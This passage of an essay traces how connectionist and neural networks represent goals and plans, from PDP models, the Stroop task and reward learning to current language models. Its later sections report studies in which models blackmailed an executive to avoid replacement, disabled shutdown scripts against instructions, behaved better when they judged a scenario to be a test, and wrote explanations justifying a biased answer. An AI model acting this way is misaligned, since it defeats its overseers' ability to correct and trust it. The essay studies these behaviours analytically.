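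The aspirin example is better evidence that plans depend on context than that goals do. The diner wants the headache to stop, just as they would at home, and only the way of achieving this is new. The example also doesn't favour networks over symbols because, as Smolensky notes, Schank had already described a way to construct scripts when needed using symbols. Harmony theory in 1986 covered only the interpretation of a fixed situation, and Smolensky writes that it would need extending to events that unfold over time, such as a conversation with a waitress.

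He mentions goals once more, as something a network might fill in. Given some of a story's events and some of what its characters want, the network would supply the rest. But a network can learn to work out what a character wants without wanting it itself.

### A network with an intention

*On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) presented a working model of attention in which a unit stood for an intention. It modelled the Stroop task, in which people see colour words in coloured ink and either read the word or name the ink colour. Reading the word takes roughly 350 to 450 milliseconds, and naming the ink colour takes 550 to 650. If the word GREEN appears in red ink, naming the colour takes about 100 milliseconds longer than it does for a row of red Xs. A matching word speeds up naming by 20 to 50 milliseconds. The ink colour has almost no effect on reading.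 Since the same card can be used for both tasks, the difference in response must come from the person's intention.

In the layered network, one pathway leads from ink colours to the responses "red" and "green", and another leads from printed words to the same responses. Two further units represent the tasks of naming colours and reading words. Each task unit only makes one of the pathways more sensitive. It doesn't connect to the responses and carries no information about the right answer.

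This works because the sigmoid curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Each intermediate unit has a built-in input of about −4, which puts it on the flat part. The task unit adds 4 to every intermediate unit in its own pathway, moving them to the steep part. After training, red ink adds 2.20 to one of the intermediate units for colour. This raises the unit's activation from 0.50 to 0.90 when the task is to name colours, but only from 0.02 to 0.14 when the task is to read. The word RED adds 2.63 to an intermediate unit in the word pathway, where the connections are stronger. So even when the task is to name the ink colour, the word raises that unit's activation from 0.02 to 0.20, and some of that activation reaches the responses.

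Cohen and colleagues trained the network with backpropagation and made the word pathway stronger by presenting words about ten times as often as colours, because they assumed people have had far more practice at reading. They never presented a word and a colour together during training. When they did so afterwards, the network reproduced all the main findings: reading was faster, words interfered with naming colours, and colours barely affected reading. As in people, a conflicting word also slowed the network more than a matching word helped it. They didn't design the network to do this, but it happens partly because the sigmoid flattens near the top, so extra support for an active response raises its activation less than the same amount of opposition lowers it.

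The exact times are weaker evidence because the researchers converted the network's processing cycles into milliseconds by fitting them to human data, and adjusted the strength of attention separately for different experiments. The order of the results and the lopsided effect of conflict are more convincing because they come from the network's structure and training.

In 1988, Colin MacLeod and Kevin Dunbar taught people to use colour words as names for unfamiliar shapes. After a day of training, a shape's colour interfered with naming the shape, but the shape's name had no effect on naming the colour. After 20 days, the pattern had reversed. Cohen and colleagues conclude that processes don't divide neatly into automatic and controlled ones. In their model, both kinds use the same mechanism but differ in the strength of their pathways, which grows gradually with use. An intention can therefore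 control behaviour in one situation and partly fail in another, where it competes with a stronger habit, even though the unit for the intention is equally active in both.

Other researchers have since applied the model widely. According to *Top down Cognitive Control from Sustained PFC Firing*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter on the prefrontal cortex, the model fits a remarkable range of phenomena once its units are relabeled.

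In the simulations, however, the researchers switched on the task unit themselves. They also set the strengths of its connections, although they report that a network can learn these. They assume that "some other module" interprets the instructions and passes on the result, so their network cannot itself form the intentions it acts on.

### Who chooses the task

A candidate for that other module already existed in *Attention to Action* (1980), by Donald Norman, a psychologist at San Diego, and Tim Shallice, who worked at a psychology unit in Cambridge. The paper divides the control of behaviour into two levels. Norman and Shallice thank Rumelhart and Hinton for their help with the ideas.

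At the lower level, schemas for actions compete for control. Driving a car, for example, readies the schemas for steering, braking and overtaking. Each schema has an activation value that rises when the surroundings match its trigger conditions and falls when an incompatible schema is active. A schema takes control when its value passes a threshold. It then normally stays in control, even if its activation drops, until it reaches its goal, finishes its operations or meets an obstacle. Norman and Shallice think that this competition, which they call contention scheduling, can manage most familiar behaviour without help.

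The upper level is a supervisory system. People need it when an action is new, poorly learned, dangerous or critical, or takes planning. The system raises or lowers the activation values of schemas but can't select a schema directly. The values return to normal when it stops. A large enough change can make a person act without the usual trigger, or hold back a habit whose trigger is present. Motivation works in a similar way but more slowly, by favouring schemas that serve long-term goals.

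Norman and Shallice find some support for their theory in a 1972 experiment in which pianists played while doing a second task. The second task disrupted everyone's playing except the most accomplished pianist's. The others found parts of the music difficult, and on this theory they needed the supervisor at those moments. That is a reasonable reading of a very small experiment, but the best pianist may also have had the strongest habits, which would explain the result without a supervisor.

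The task units in the Stroop model act much like this supervisor, since they change the balance between pathways and leave the pathways to produce the answer. The supervisor also fits the 1986 idea that a goal is one input among several, but it adds a separate part of the system that can keep influencing processing in the same direction while the surroundings change. However, a supervisor must detect when a situation is dangerous or a plan is failing, and it needs some standard for deciding what to do. Those look like goals, so the theory still has to explain where the supervisor's own goals come from.

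Norman raised the matter again in 1986, in the closing chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's two PDP volumes, where he disagreed with the idea that context and competition are enough. He called for separate systems to evaluate what the networks produced and control what they did. A result can have high goodness without serving anyone's purpose.

### Shards of value

In *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner (2022) give context a much larger role. They describe a person's values as many learned influences on decisions, which they call shards. A shard becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. In one example, a baby happens to get some juice. The pleasant taste strengthens the processing that led to it, much of which was responding to the sight of juice nearby, so the baby develops a tendency to reach for juice when it is in view. Later, when the child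 can predict the results of actions, the same shard can favour a plan to fetch juice from another room.

The theory tries to explain why people's values can seem inconsistent. Many people would jump into a river to save a drowning child but would not give a few thousand dollars to save a child abroad. According to Pope and Turner, seeing the drowning child activates a shard that a charity's appeal barely activates.

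The comparison between shards and PDP came later, and Rumelhart and colleagues gave no account in 1986 of how rewards create goals. They also describe a goal as the activity itself, whereas a shard is always present in the weights and becomes active when the context suits it. The line detectors in their noughts-and-crosses network are a closer match to shards. Each detector responds to a particular kind of situation and supports a particular move, and the network usually makes the move with the most support. However, Rumelhart and colleagues set the detectors' priorities by hand, while shards are supposed to develop through reward.

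Turner and several colleagues then looked for something like shards in a trained network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), they studied a network that moves a mouse through pictures of mazes. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

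The choice depended on the layout. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close to the point where the two routes parted. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers had allowed for the length of the route, although walls could block the direct path. They found eleven channels in the network, each a grid of units covering the whole maze, that tracked where the cheese was. They could often draw the mouse towards a place they chose by changing the activity in these channels, but their control was only partial. Several parts of the network represented the cheese's location at once.

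The network learned more than one target, and the context affects which one it pursues. This is consistent with shard theory, but also with a single ranking in which cheese and corners are good and long walks are bad, since an agent with that ranking would go to whichever target offered the better balance of reward and walking distance. The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain with a single ranking, because straight-line distance doesn't change what the mouse gets or how far it must walk. But the effect could come from an error in estimating distance rather than from the network's goals. The study also concerns a small network with one simple task, so it is weak evidence that a language model's goals have the same form.

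### Roles, prompts and long tasks

An instruction to a language model is one input among others. Developers usually begin with a system prompt, a text that describes the model's role and goals. Through attention, this text influences how the model processes everything that follows, as do the user's requests, any documents in the input and the model's own earlier output. This is close to what Rumelhart and colleagues imagined, except that the model has to recompute the goal's pattern from the text at each step.

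*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested how well such a goal lasts. Models were given a goal in the system prompt, put in charge of simulated investments and exposed to competing objectives during the task. All of them drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Drift correlated with a growing tendency for a model to continue the pattern of its earlier behaviour. This resembles the Stroop result, with a long record of past actions in place of years of reading practice. The comparison is limited because practice changes a network's weights, while a long record changes only its input.

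The models in that study are now old. The better result is as informative as the drift, because if a goal from a prompt can survive 100,000 tokens of distraction, then context can maintain a goal as well as replace it.

A change of circumstances can have larger effects. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, placed sixteen models in fictional companies where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from every developer tested sometimes blackmailed the executive, but not in a control version with no threat of replacement and no conflict between the model's goal and the company's. In another version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the cases where it concluded that the situation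 was real, and in 6.5 per cent of the cases where it concluded that the situation was a test. The cases were grouped by the model's own conclusions, so the comparison doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail.

A model's behavior can depend on an instruction's position as well as its content. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They disobeyed more often when that instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because developers generally intend the system prompt to have more authority.

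Roles also depend on who else is present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than one agent working alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead or having a coordinator publish a safety specification reliably helped, but letting the agents talk in a group or criticize one another's work did not.

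In PDP terms, which the study doesn't use, the safety lead's title would work as a task unit. The agent can presumably check for problems without the title, but having it makes checking more likely. The agent also learns from the title that checking is its job and that perhaps nobody else will do it. An agent that already cared about safety could reasonably change its behaviour on learning this.

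### One goal or several

This difficulty affects nearly all the evidence for goals that depend on context, because anyone pursuing a fixed goal has to act differently when the facts differ. A commuter who carries an umbrella only on wet days doesn't change goals with the weather. The diner with the headache is another example. A capable system should adjust its behavior to the facts more than a clumsy one does. A language model might have one stable goal of following its instructions, which would make it look like a different agent under every prompt.

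The same reasoning applies to Claude Opus 4's better behaviour when it believed it was being tested. The model may have a fixed goal that its developers would dislike, which would give it a reason to behave well when it thinks they are watching. Or it may have no such goal, and might behave well because tests resemble the part of its training in which good behaviour earned high scores. The 55 and 6.5 per cent figures fit both explanations, but the two lead to different expectations about safety because only the first involves a hidden aim that persists between situations.

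To test whether an agent's goal is fixed or formed by context, an experimenter has to change the context while keeping the available actions, their results and the agent's information about those results the same. The experimenter could, for example, change the wording, the agent's title or the record of what it did earlier. If the agent then prefers a different outcome, no fixed ranking of those outcomes can explain its choices.

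For the teams, researchers could tell the agent in both conditions exactly which checks other people will make. If the agent checked less in a team only because it expected colleagues to do the work, the difference should vanish. If it still checks less when it knows that nobody else will check, being in a team has changed how much weight it gives to safety. For the suspected test, researchers could make clear to the model that nobody will read the results or use them in any decision. A model that behaves well for strategic reasons would then have little reason to continue, whereas a model that responds to the look of a test should still behave well. However, the model might not believe the assurance, which would spoil the experiment.

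A change in behaviour can also come from a lapse rather than a change in goal. People in the Stroop task occasionally begin to say the word when they mean to name the ink. One way to distinguish the two is to give the agent a decision about the future in each context, such as whether to lock in a rule for its later investments. An agent with a stable goal and poor concentration should choose the same rule in both contexts and welcome one that guards against its lapses, whereas an agent whose goal shifts with context would choose conflicting rules.

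Researchers can also intervene inside a network. If one representation drives behaviour in many contexts, altering it should change behaviour in all of them. In the maze network, altering the eleven channels mainly affected the network's tendency to move toward the cheese, which suggests that its tendency to move toward the corner depends at least partly on something else. Running this kind of test on a language model requires a way to find and alter the directions in its activity that correspond to goals.

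Of the studies on language models, Arike and colleagues' study comes closest to the behavioural test, because the instruction stayed the same while the model's history changed. The models that drifted did not act on one fixed ranking, unless they had one and only lapsed in following it. The best model behaved almost as a model with a stable goal would, at least over tasks of that length and with those distractions.

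## Planning by imagined outcomes and written symbols

A network that has settled stays as it is until its input changes. Giving it a goal as a pattern of activity doesn't help, because if the goal and the surroundings stay the same, so does the input. Yet people can keep thinking in a quiet room. Rumelhart and colleagues call this difficulty the problem of control.

Surroundings change, so someone watching a film settles on a new interpretation with every scene. But Rumelhart and colleagues find this account too passive to be complete. They suggest that a system can also change its own input by acting on the world, imagining the result of acting, or writing something down and reading it back. They guess that settling takes a few tenths of a second and that a settled state then lasts about half a second, so a thought that takes several seconds, such as a plan, would have to be a chain of settled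 states.

### A game against itself

The noughts-and-crosses network settles on a state that includes a move, the opponent replies, and the network settles again from the new board. It has five line detectors for each of the board's eight lines. One responds if the line is empty. For each player, one detector responds to one or more of that player's pieces in an otherwise open line, and another responds to a pair of them. An active detector excites the moves on its line. Occupied squares suppress moves to those squares, and the moves inhibit one another, so usually only the strongest stays active.

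Suppose a pair of the network's own pieces adds 30 to the score of a move on that line, an opposing pair adds 10, a single piece of either kind in an open line adds 2, and an empty line adds 1. These numbers are invented, but they follow the priorities the researchers describe. In their sample run, the network holds the centre and the opponent holds both top corners. The top-middle square scores 14: 10 for the opposing pair, 2 because the single-piece detector also responds to a pair, and 2 for the network's own piece in the middle column. No other square scores more than 4, so the network blocks. If it could complete a line of its own, that square would score at least 32. Random updating sometimes lets a slightly weaker move win, but never when the scores differ this much.

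The network has no search tree, the branching record of possible moves and replies that a conventional chess program builds, and no number for the value of winning. A well-known trap shows that it doesn't look ahead. The opponent holds two opposite corners and the network holds the centre. With the numbers above, each free corner gets 6 and each side square gets 4, so the network will usually take a corner. That loses, because the opponent has to block the diagonal, which creates two open pairs at once. A side square would have led to a draw. Changing the weights wouldn't help as long as they are positive and the same for every line, because a free corner gets the same input as a side square plus input from one more line with an enemy piece in it.

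Rumelhart and colleagues propose a second network, a mental model, which takes an intended action and predicts the sensory input that would follow. If the prediction replaces the real input, the system can run through a series of actions without performing any. In a game, this could reveal a trap before the system makes a move. The researchers think this may also be why mentally rehearsing a movement improves it. Someone with a good enough model of another person could even lose an imaginary argument with them.

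For noughts and crosses, they modeled the opponent with a copy of the same network and swapped the copy's board inputs, so that it treated the opponent's pieces as its own. Each network's move became part of the other's input. In the game they show, the imagined opponent responds badly to the opening and the first network wins.

In the trap, the imagined game would end in defeat, but the system has no mechanism to detect the defeat, return to the starting position and try a side square. Rumelhart and colleagues write that a mental model lets us judge the consequences of our actions, but their networks only generate the consequences. The hand-set weights only rank moves on the current board. Choosing between two imagined games requires some standard for comparing how they end, so their account of planning would need a preference about outcomes.

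### Pencil and paper

Few people can look at 343 × 822 and see the answer. If they write one number above the other, though, they can easily see that a 6 goes under the right-hand column, and writing it down makes the next step easy to see too. They eventually reach 281,946 by only multiplying and adding small numbers. Rumelhart and colleagues suspect that this is the main kind of symbol processing people do. It relies on recognizing patterns, predicting the results of actions and handling objects, all of which they think networks can do well.

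People then learn to imagine what they would write on paper. Given that all A are B and no C are B, a student can draw a circle for A inside a larger one for B, put C outside both, and see that no A are C. Later the student can picture the circles without drawing them. Rumelhart and colleagues argue that the mental skill comes from the physical one, though they offer no experiment to show this. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they make a similar claim about language, that people first respond to instructions from others and later give instructions to themselves.

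Notes on paper also let people inspect an intermediate step, see something in it that they hadn't intended, and change course. But good notations are hard to invent, and most people get theirs from their culture. Rumelhart and colleagues wonder whether inventing new ones is "the highest human intellectual ability".

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) divides the mind into a "conscious rule interpreter" and an "intuitive processor". The interpreter follows explicit instructions, such as those in a law or a physics textbook, one step at a time. Beginners can use such rules, and different people can check that they reach the same conclusion. The intuitive processor handles perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the hunches of experts. As people gain skill, it takes over work from the interpreter.

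Smolensky takes intuition to be the work of a network whose units stand for features finer than any conscious concept, so rules describe its behaviour only approximately. Cognitive scientists had usually assumed that intuition used the same kind of rules people follow consciously, but applied them unconsciously. He thinks that conscious rule-following also depends on networks, through their capacity for memory and language. So a person can have a plan in words that their intuition doesn't support, as when a driver who means to stop at the shop takes the usual turning for home.

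### Plans inside plans

Smolensky admitted that it was "far from clear" whether connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level tasks. In the same year, the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that these models were the wrong kind of theory for thought. Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, a regularity they call systematicity. It is easy to explain if thoughts have parts that can change places, as words do in a sentence. But if thoughts are just sets of active units linked by association, a mind could have one of the two thoughts and be unable to form the other.

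The same argument applies to plans. Earning money in order to travel is a different plan from travelling in order to earn money, but a network that only switches on its units for earning and travelling represents both plans the same way. Nested goals add to the difficulty. Someone who travels to earn money for a course has to return to the goal of taking the course once they have the money. Rumelhart and colleagues point out that a set of units can hold only one pattern at a time. If a subgoal's pattern replaces that of the larger goal, the network has to store the larger goal elsewhere.

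*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. Either networks can't explain systematicity and fail as a theory of the mind, or they explain it by implementing a language of thought, which makes them only an implementation of the older theory.

Smolensky replied that the critics had overlooked what distributed representations can do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, he is famous for using tensor products to tie a thing to its role. In a simplified version, the pattern for earning is (1, 2) and the pattern for travelling is (3, 1). The pattern for the role of aim is (1, 1), and the pattern for the role of means is (1, −1). The network multiplies each number in an action's pattern by each number in its role's pattern, then adds the results for the two actions. Earning in order to travel becomes (4, 2, 3, −1), and travelling in order to earn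 becomes (4, −2, 3, 1). The two plans have different patterns, and the network can still recover their parts. Averaging the first two numbers and then the last two gives the aim, which is (3, 1) in the first plan and (1, 2) in the second. A whole plan can also fill a role in a larger one, though in this version each level of nesting doubles the length of the pattern.

Fodor (1997) still rejected the solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*. On the classical view, the parts of a thought must be present in it and help to cause what happens next. The word "travel" is on the page whenever the sentence is, but (3, 1) appears nowhere in (4, 2, 3, −1) until something extracts it. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, defenders of networks claim that their models can have parts and respond to structure without being classical. In *Autonomy, implementation and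 cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) add that connectionists had been trying to represent structure all along, so structure can't be the main point of disagreement.

Planning depends more on whether a network can use nested structure reliably than on whether the parts are present in Fodor's sense. Jeffrey Elman's 1991 network offers some early evidence. It learned to predict the next word in sentences like "Any man that chases dogs that chase cats runs", where the verb must agree with "man" despite the nouns in between. This is a little like resuming a goal after two subgoals. On Elman's measure the network made no errors, even on new sentences, but its vocabulary had only 23 words, and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that it couldn't extend the skill to new words. Language models now write long programs full of nested instructions, using names they have just made up,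 so the practical objection is much weaker. The dilemma remains because nobody knows in general whether these models succeed by implementing something classical.

### Written reasoning in language models

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of calculation before producing each word. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input to the next, which breaks a long problem into many short ones, as a person does with pencil and paper. Nobody in the PDP group predicted these systems, but they fit the 1986 account well. They also get their notations from human culture, by training on text.

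The most striking example so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on November 20, 2026, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). No single settled state could hold an argument that long. In the 1986 account, a person still has to see that each step is right. Lean applies exact rules instead, so a proof that passes is correct however it was found.

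Without such a checker, a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. A model that does this must represent the answer before it writes the argument, so its real plan, if it has one, is in its internal activity rather than in its written explanation.

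### Looking ahead without writing

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without a separate model of the world. They count a system as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them.

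They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. A probe could predict from the activity for each square whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the activity pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the network walked the long way in 98.8 per cent of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 per cent. With random patterns of similar size, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

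The plans also improved when the researchers made the network stand still for five steps before acting. The network seemed to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because most of it comes from examples in which the network dropped a blocked route for a longer one.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of the mechanism in a network of this type. Some channels store future moves, and the connections between them shift activity by one square in the direction of each move, so the weights contain a partial model of what actions do. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps until another route can take over. The repeated updating and the competition between routes closely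 resemble the PDP account, but the 1986 version used hand-set weights and separate networks to choose actions and predict their results, whereas training produced both functions in this single network.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar finding in Leela Chess Zero. Leela normally works with a separate search program, but the researchers tested its network alone, which picks a move in one pass through its layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In each puzzle, they replaced the activity for a single square with activity from a slightly altered position. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. Interfering with it in one of the later layers reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50 per cent chance into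 13 per cent. A probe could also identify the second move with 92 per cent accuracy. The researchers deliberately chose difficult puzzles and don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that Leela's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers more than one line of play.

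A network can find the right plan and still not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favoured the winning move but its final output was a different move. Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with quieter moves. Its look-ahead was working normally. A second output estimates the chance of winning, and in 97 per cent of these puzzles that output was higher for the position after the correct move. When the researchers altered the activity to weaken Leela's bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. This resembles the Stroop task, in which a strong habit of reading competes with the intention to name a colour. The noughts-and-crosses network would behave the same way if it had a look-ahead unit that supported moves less strongly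 than its line detectors do.

Evidence about language models is more mixed. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse that ended in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line, and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a representation of a different word at the line break in 25 poems, the next line ended with that word 70 per cent of the time. But they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

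In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the words before it. They asked Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an", partly because it already represented "accountant", while smaller models often wrote "a". In rhyming couplets, though, even the larger Qwen models seldom planned far ahead.

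*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows why the requirement matters. In the largest model from each of three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced that activity, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of attempts. The other models still relied on the last word of the previous line. Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, and both found that the signs of planning grew with model size.

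### Whose goal a plan serves

A plan needs an aim, but the aim can disappear once the plan is complete. Claude's aim of reaching "rabbit" lasted for one line of verse, and inserting a different word had an effect only at the line break. The ability to plan also doesn't determine whose aims it serves. Rumelhart and colleagues created their imagined opponent by swapping two sets of inputs, and the same weights then produced the other side's moves. A language model does something similar when it writes a convincing plan for a villain.

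Lasting tendencies don't have to come from planning. Leela's tendency to play safely persists across thousands of positions and sometimes overrides its plan. So we can't tell whether a network has a lasting goal by checking whether it looks ahead.

In a footnote, Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest a stricter test, that a system has a goal only if a state representing that goal helps to cause its behaviour. Smolensky had written that the only reason a river isn't a cognitive system is that it can't satisfy many goals under many conditions. They reply that a river heading for the sea could count as having any number of goals, starting with getting halfway there. People differ from rivers because their representations of goals help to cause what they do. By this standard, the noughts-and-crosses network doesn't have the goal of winning. The Sokoban network does represent routes, and these representations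 cause its behaviour. The experiments by Bush and colleagues don't settle whether it also represents the aim of getting the boxes home, separately from any route.

Written symbols could make goals last longer, because a sentence in a file remains after a pattern of activity fades. An AI agent that writes down its aim and rereads it can pursue that aim for days, even if the network doesn't retain it between sessions. This follows from Rumelhart and colleagues' view that people can remember an instruction and repeat it to themselves, though they didn't discuss goals in this context.

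Because other people can edit a goal of this kind, researchers could replace the goal in an agent's notes halfway through a task and remove any other trace of the original from its input. If the agent simply adopts the new goal, the old one existed only in the notes. If it drifts back to the original, its weights must also incline it toward that goal, most likely because training rewarded it.

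## Networks designed to seek reward

Most PDP networks learned without reward, but other connectionists of the same period made reward central to learning. They started from the work of Harry Klopf, a US Air Force researcher who thought the brain consists of pleasure-seeking cells.

### Klopf's hedonistic neuron

In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems* (1972), Klopf called his theory "heterostatic" because he believed that living systems push some quantity towards a maximum. A homeostatic system, such as a thermostat, keeps a quantity steady. Smolensky's cockroach, which keeps its food and oxygen within narrow limits, is much more like the thermostat.

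Klopf's 1982 book, *The Hedonistic Neuron*, applies the idea of reward seeking to single cells. *Review of "The Hedonistic Neuron"* (1983) quotes its central postulate, that neurons "seek" excitation and "avoid" inhibition, within limits that normally prevent an epileptic fit. When a neuron fires, the connections that were active briefly become eligible for change. If more excitation follows, the eligible excitatory connections grow stronger, and if inhibition follows, the eligible inhibitory ones do. The neuron therefore learns from the consequences of its firing, much as a rat learns from the consequences of pressing a lever, whereas changes under Hebb's rule do not depend on what happens after the neuron fires.

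Sutton and Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, describes Klopf's complaint that researchers were losing essential aspects of adaptive behaviour by concentrating on networks that correct their errors. Such networks learn only to match targets that someone else supplies. Klopf thought this work left out the drive to get some result from the environment, and to steer it towards desired ends and away from undesired ones.

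Sutton and Barto began working together at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s on a project to explore Klopf's theory. They kept the idea of learning from consequences and turned it into algorithms that others could test.

### Learning without the right answer

A reward, unlike a teacher's target, only evaluates what the network did. If a move earns 0.6, that reward doesn't show whether another move would have earned 0.9 or nothing, so the network has to try different moves and compare the results. Sutton and Barto object to calling ordinary error correction "trial and error" because a network that receives the answer doesn't need to try alternatives.

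The associative reward-penalty rule, which Barto and P. Anandan published in 1985, shows how one unit can learn this way. The unit comes on with probability p, calculated from its net input with the usual sigmoid. Its action, a, is 1 if it comes on and 0 if it doesn't. Each weight then changes by

ρ × (a − p) × sender's activation after a reward, or

λ × ρ × (1 − a − p) × sender's activation after a penalty,

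where ρ is the learning rate and λ, usually a small number, makes penalties count for less than rewards.

In the first section's example, the unit's senders have activations of 1, 0.5 and 0, and its weights are 2, −1 and 3. Its net input is 1.5, so it comes on with probability 0.82. After a reward, the rule treats whatever the unit did as correct. With ρ = 0.5, if the unit comes on and a reward follows, the first weight rises to about 2.09 and the second to about −0.95, as they did under the delta rule with a target of 1. If a penalty follows instead, the rule treats the opposite action as correct but makes a much smaller change. With λ = 0.1, the first weight falls to about 1.96, the second falls to about −1.02, and the probability of coming on drops to 0.81.

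Barto and Anandan proved that, under certain conditions, a single unit comes to favour the better action for each input, and that a smaller λ makes this more reliable. In a network, every unit can receive the same reward signal and apply the rule separately, without the error calculation for hidden units that backpropagation requires. But each unit's effect on the reward is small and mixed with the effects of all the others, so learning slows down as the network grows.

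### Balancing a pole

In 1983, Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson tested learning from reward on a simulated cart with a pole hinged to its top. Fifty times a second, the system pushed the cart left or right with a fixed force. It failed if the pole tipped more than 12 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track, 2.4 metres from the centre. The only feedback was a signal of −1 at each failure. In the 1960s, Bernard Widrow and Fred Smith had trained a network to balance a pole by copying a teacher who could already do it, but the new system had to learn without a teacher.

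A failure may result from a push made several seconds earlier, and the system has to work out which pushes to blame. It used two neuron-like elements. One chose the pushes, and the other, the critic, learned to predict failure. After each push, the critic calculated an internal reward:

internal reward = actual reward + 0.95 × new prediction − old prediction

Suppose the critic predicts −0.5 before a push and −0.2 after it. Nothing has failed, so the actual reward is 0, but the internal reward is −0.19 + 0.5 = 0.31. The push made the situation look safer, so the system becomes more likely to repeat it in similar situations. Recent pushes also get some of the credit, because the connections behind them stay eligible for a while, as in Klopf's neuron. Learning from changes in prediction is called temporal difference learning. The Chessprogramming wiki's *A. Harry Klopf* traces it partly to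 Klopf and partly to a draughts program that Arthur Samuel wrote in the 1950s.

The researchers compared their system with BOXES, an earlier learning program by Donald Michie and Roger Chambers. Each system had ten runs. A run ended after 100 failures or 500,000 time steps, about 2.8 hours of simulated balancing. Nearly all the new system's runs reached the time limit, whereas BOXES usually reached 100 failures first.

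The researchers made the task easier by dividing the possible positions and speeds of the cart and pole into 162 regions by hand. The system had a separate weight for each region instead of what PDP calls a distributed representation, so what it learned in one region didn't carry over to the others. It was better than the PDP networks at learning from delayed consequences but worse at generalizing.

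### Reward in the PDP volumes

None of the 26 chapter titles in Rumelhart and McClelland's two volumes mentions reward or reinforcement. The only title that includes "goal" belongs to David Zipser's chapter on place recognition, where the goal is a location that an animal is trying to reach. In their chapter on competitive learning, Rumelhart and Zipser list four kinds of learning (storing patterns, linking pairs of patterns, sorting patterns into given categories and discovering regularities), but they do not include learning from the results of one's actions.

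The two groups exchanged ideas, though. Barto took part in discussions with the PDP researchers and commented on several chapters. Ronald Williams, who developed backpropagation with Rumelhart and Hinton, later worked out REINFORCE, a general family of reward-learning rules that, on average, change the weights in the direction that increases expected reward. The reward-penalty rule belongs to this family when λ is zero and the reward is either 1 or 0. Many of the methods that developers now use to train language models on rewards combine the two traditions, since they descend from REINFORCE and use backpropagation to carry the resulting changes through the layers.

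The groups differed mainly in what they were trying to explain. A system that interprets a sentence or completes a pattern doesn't need a reward, but one that chooses actions needs some way to tell good results from bad. Norman had called for a separate system to evaluate what PDP networks produced, and the critic in the pole-balancing system did part of that job.

### Why reward might become the aim

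Klopf built the pursuit of reward into the neuron. Some AI safety researchers think that a large network could learn to pursue reward without anyone intending it. Ajeya Cotra in 2022 and Joe Carlsmith in 2023 set out versions of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever processing in the network led to a high score.
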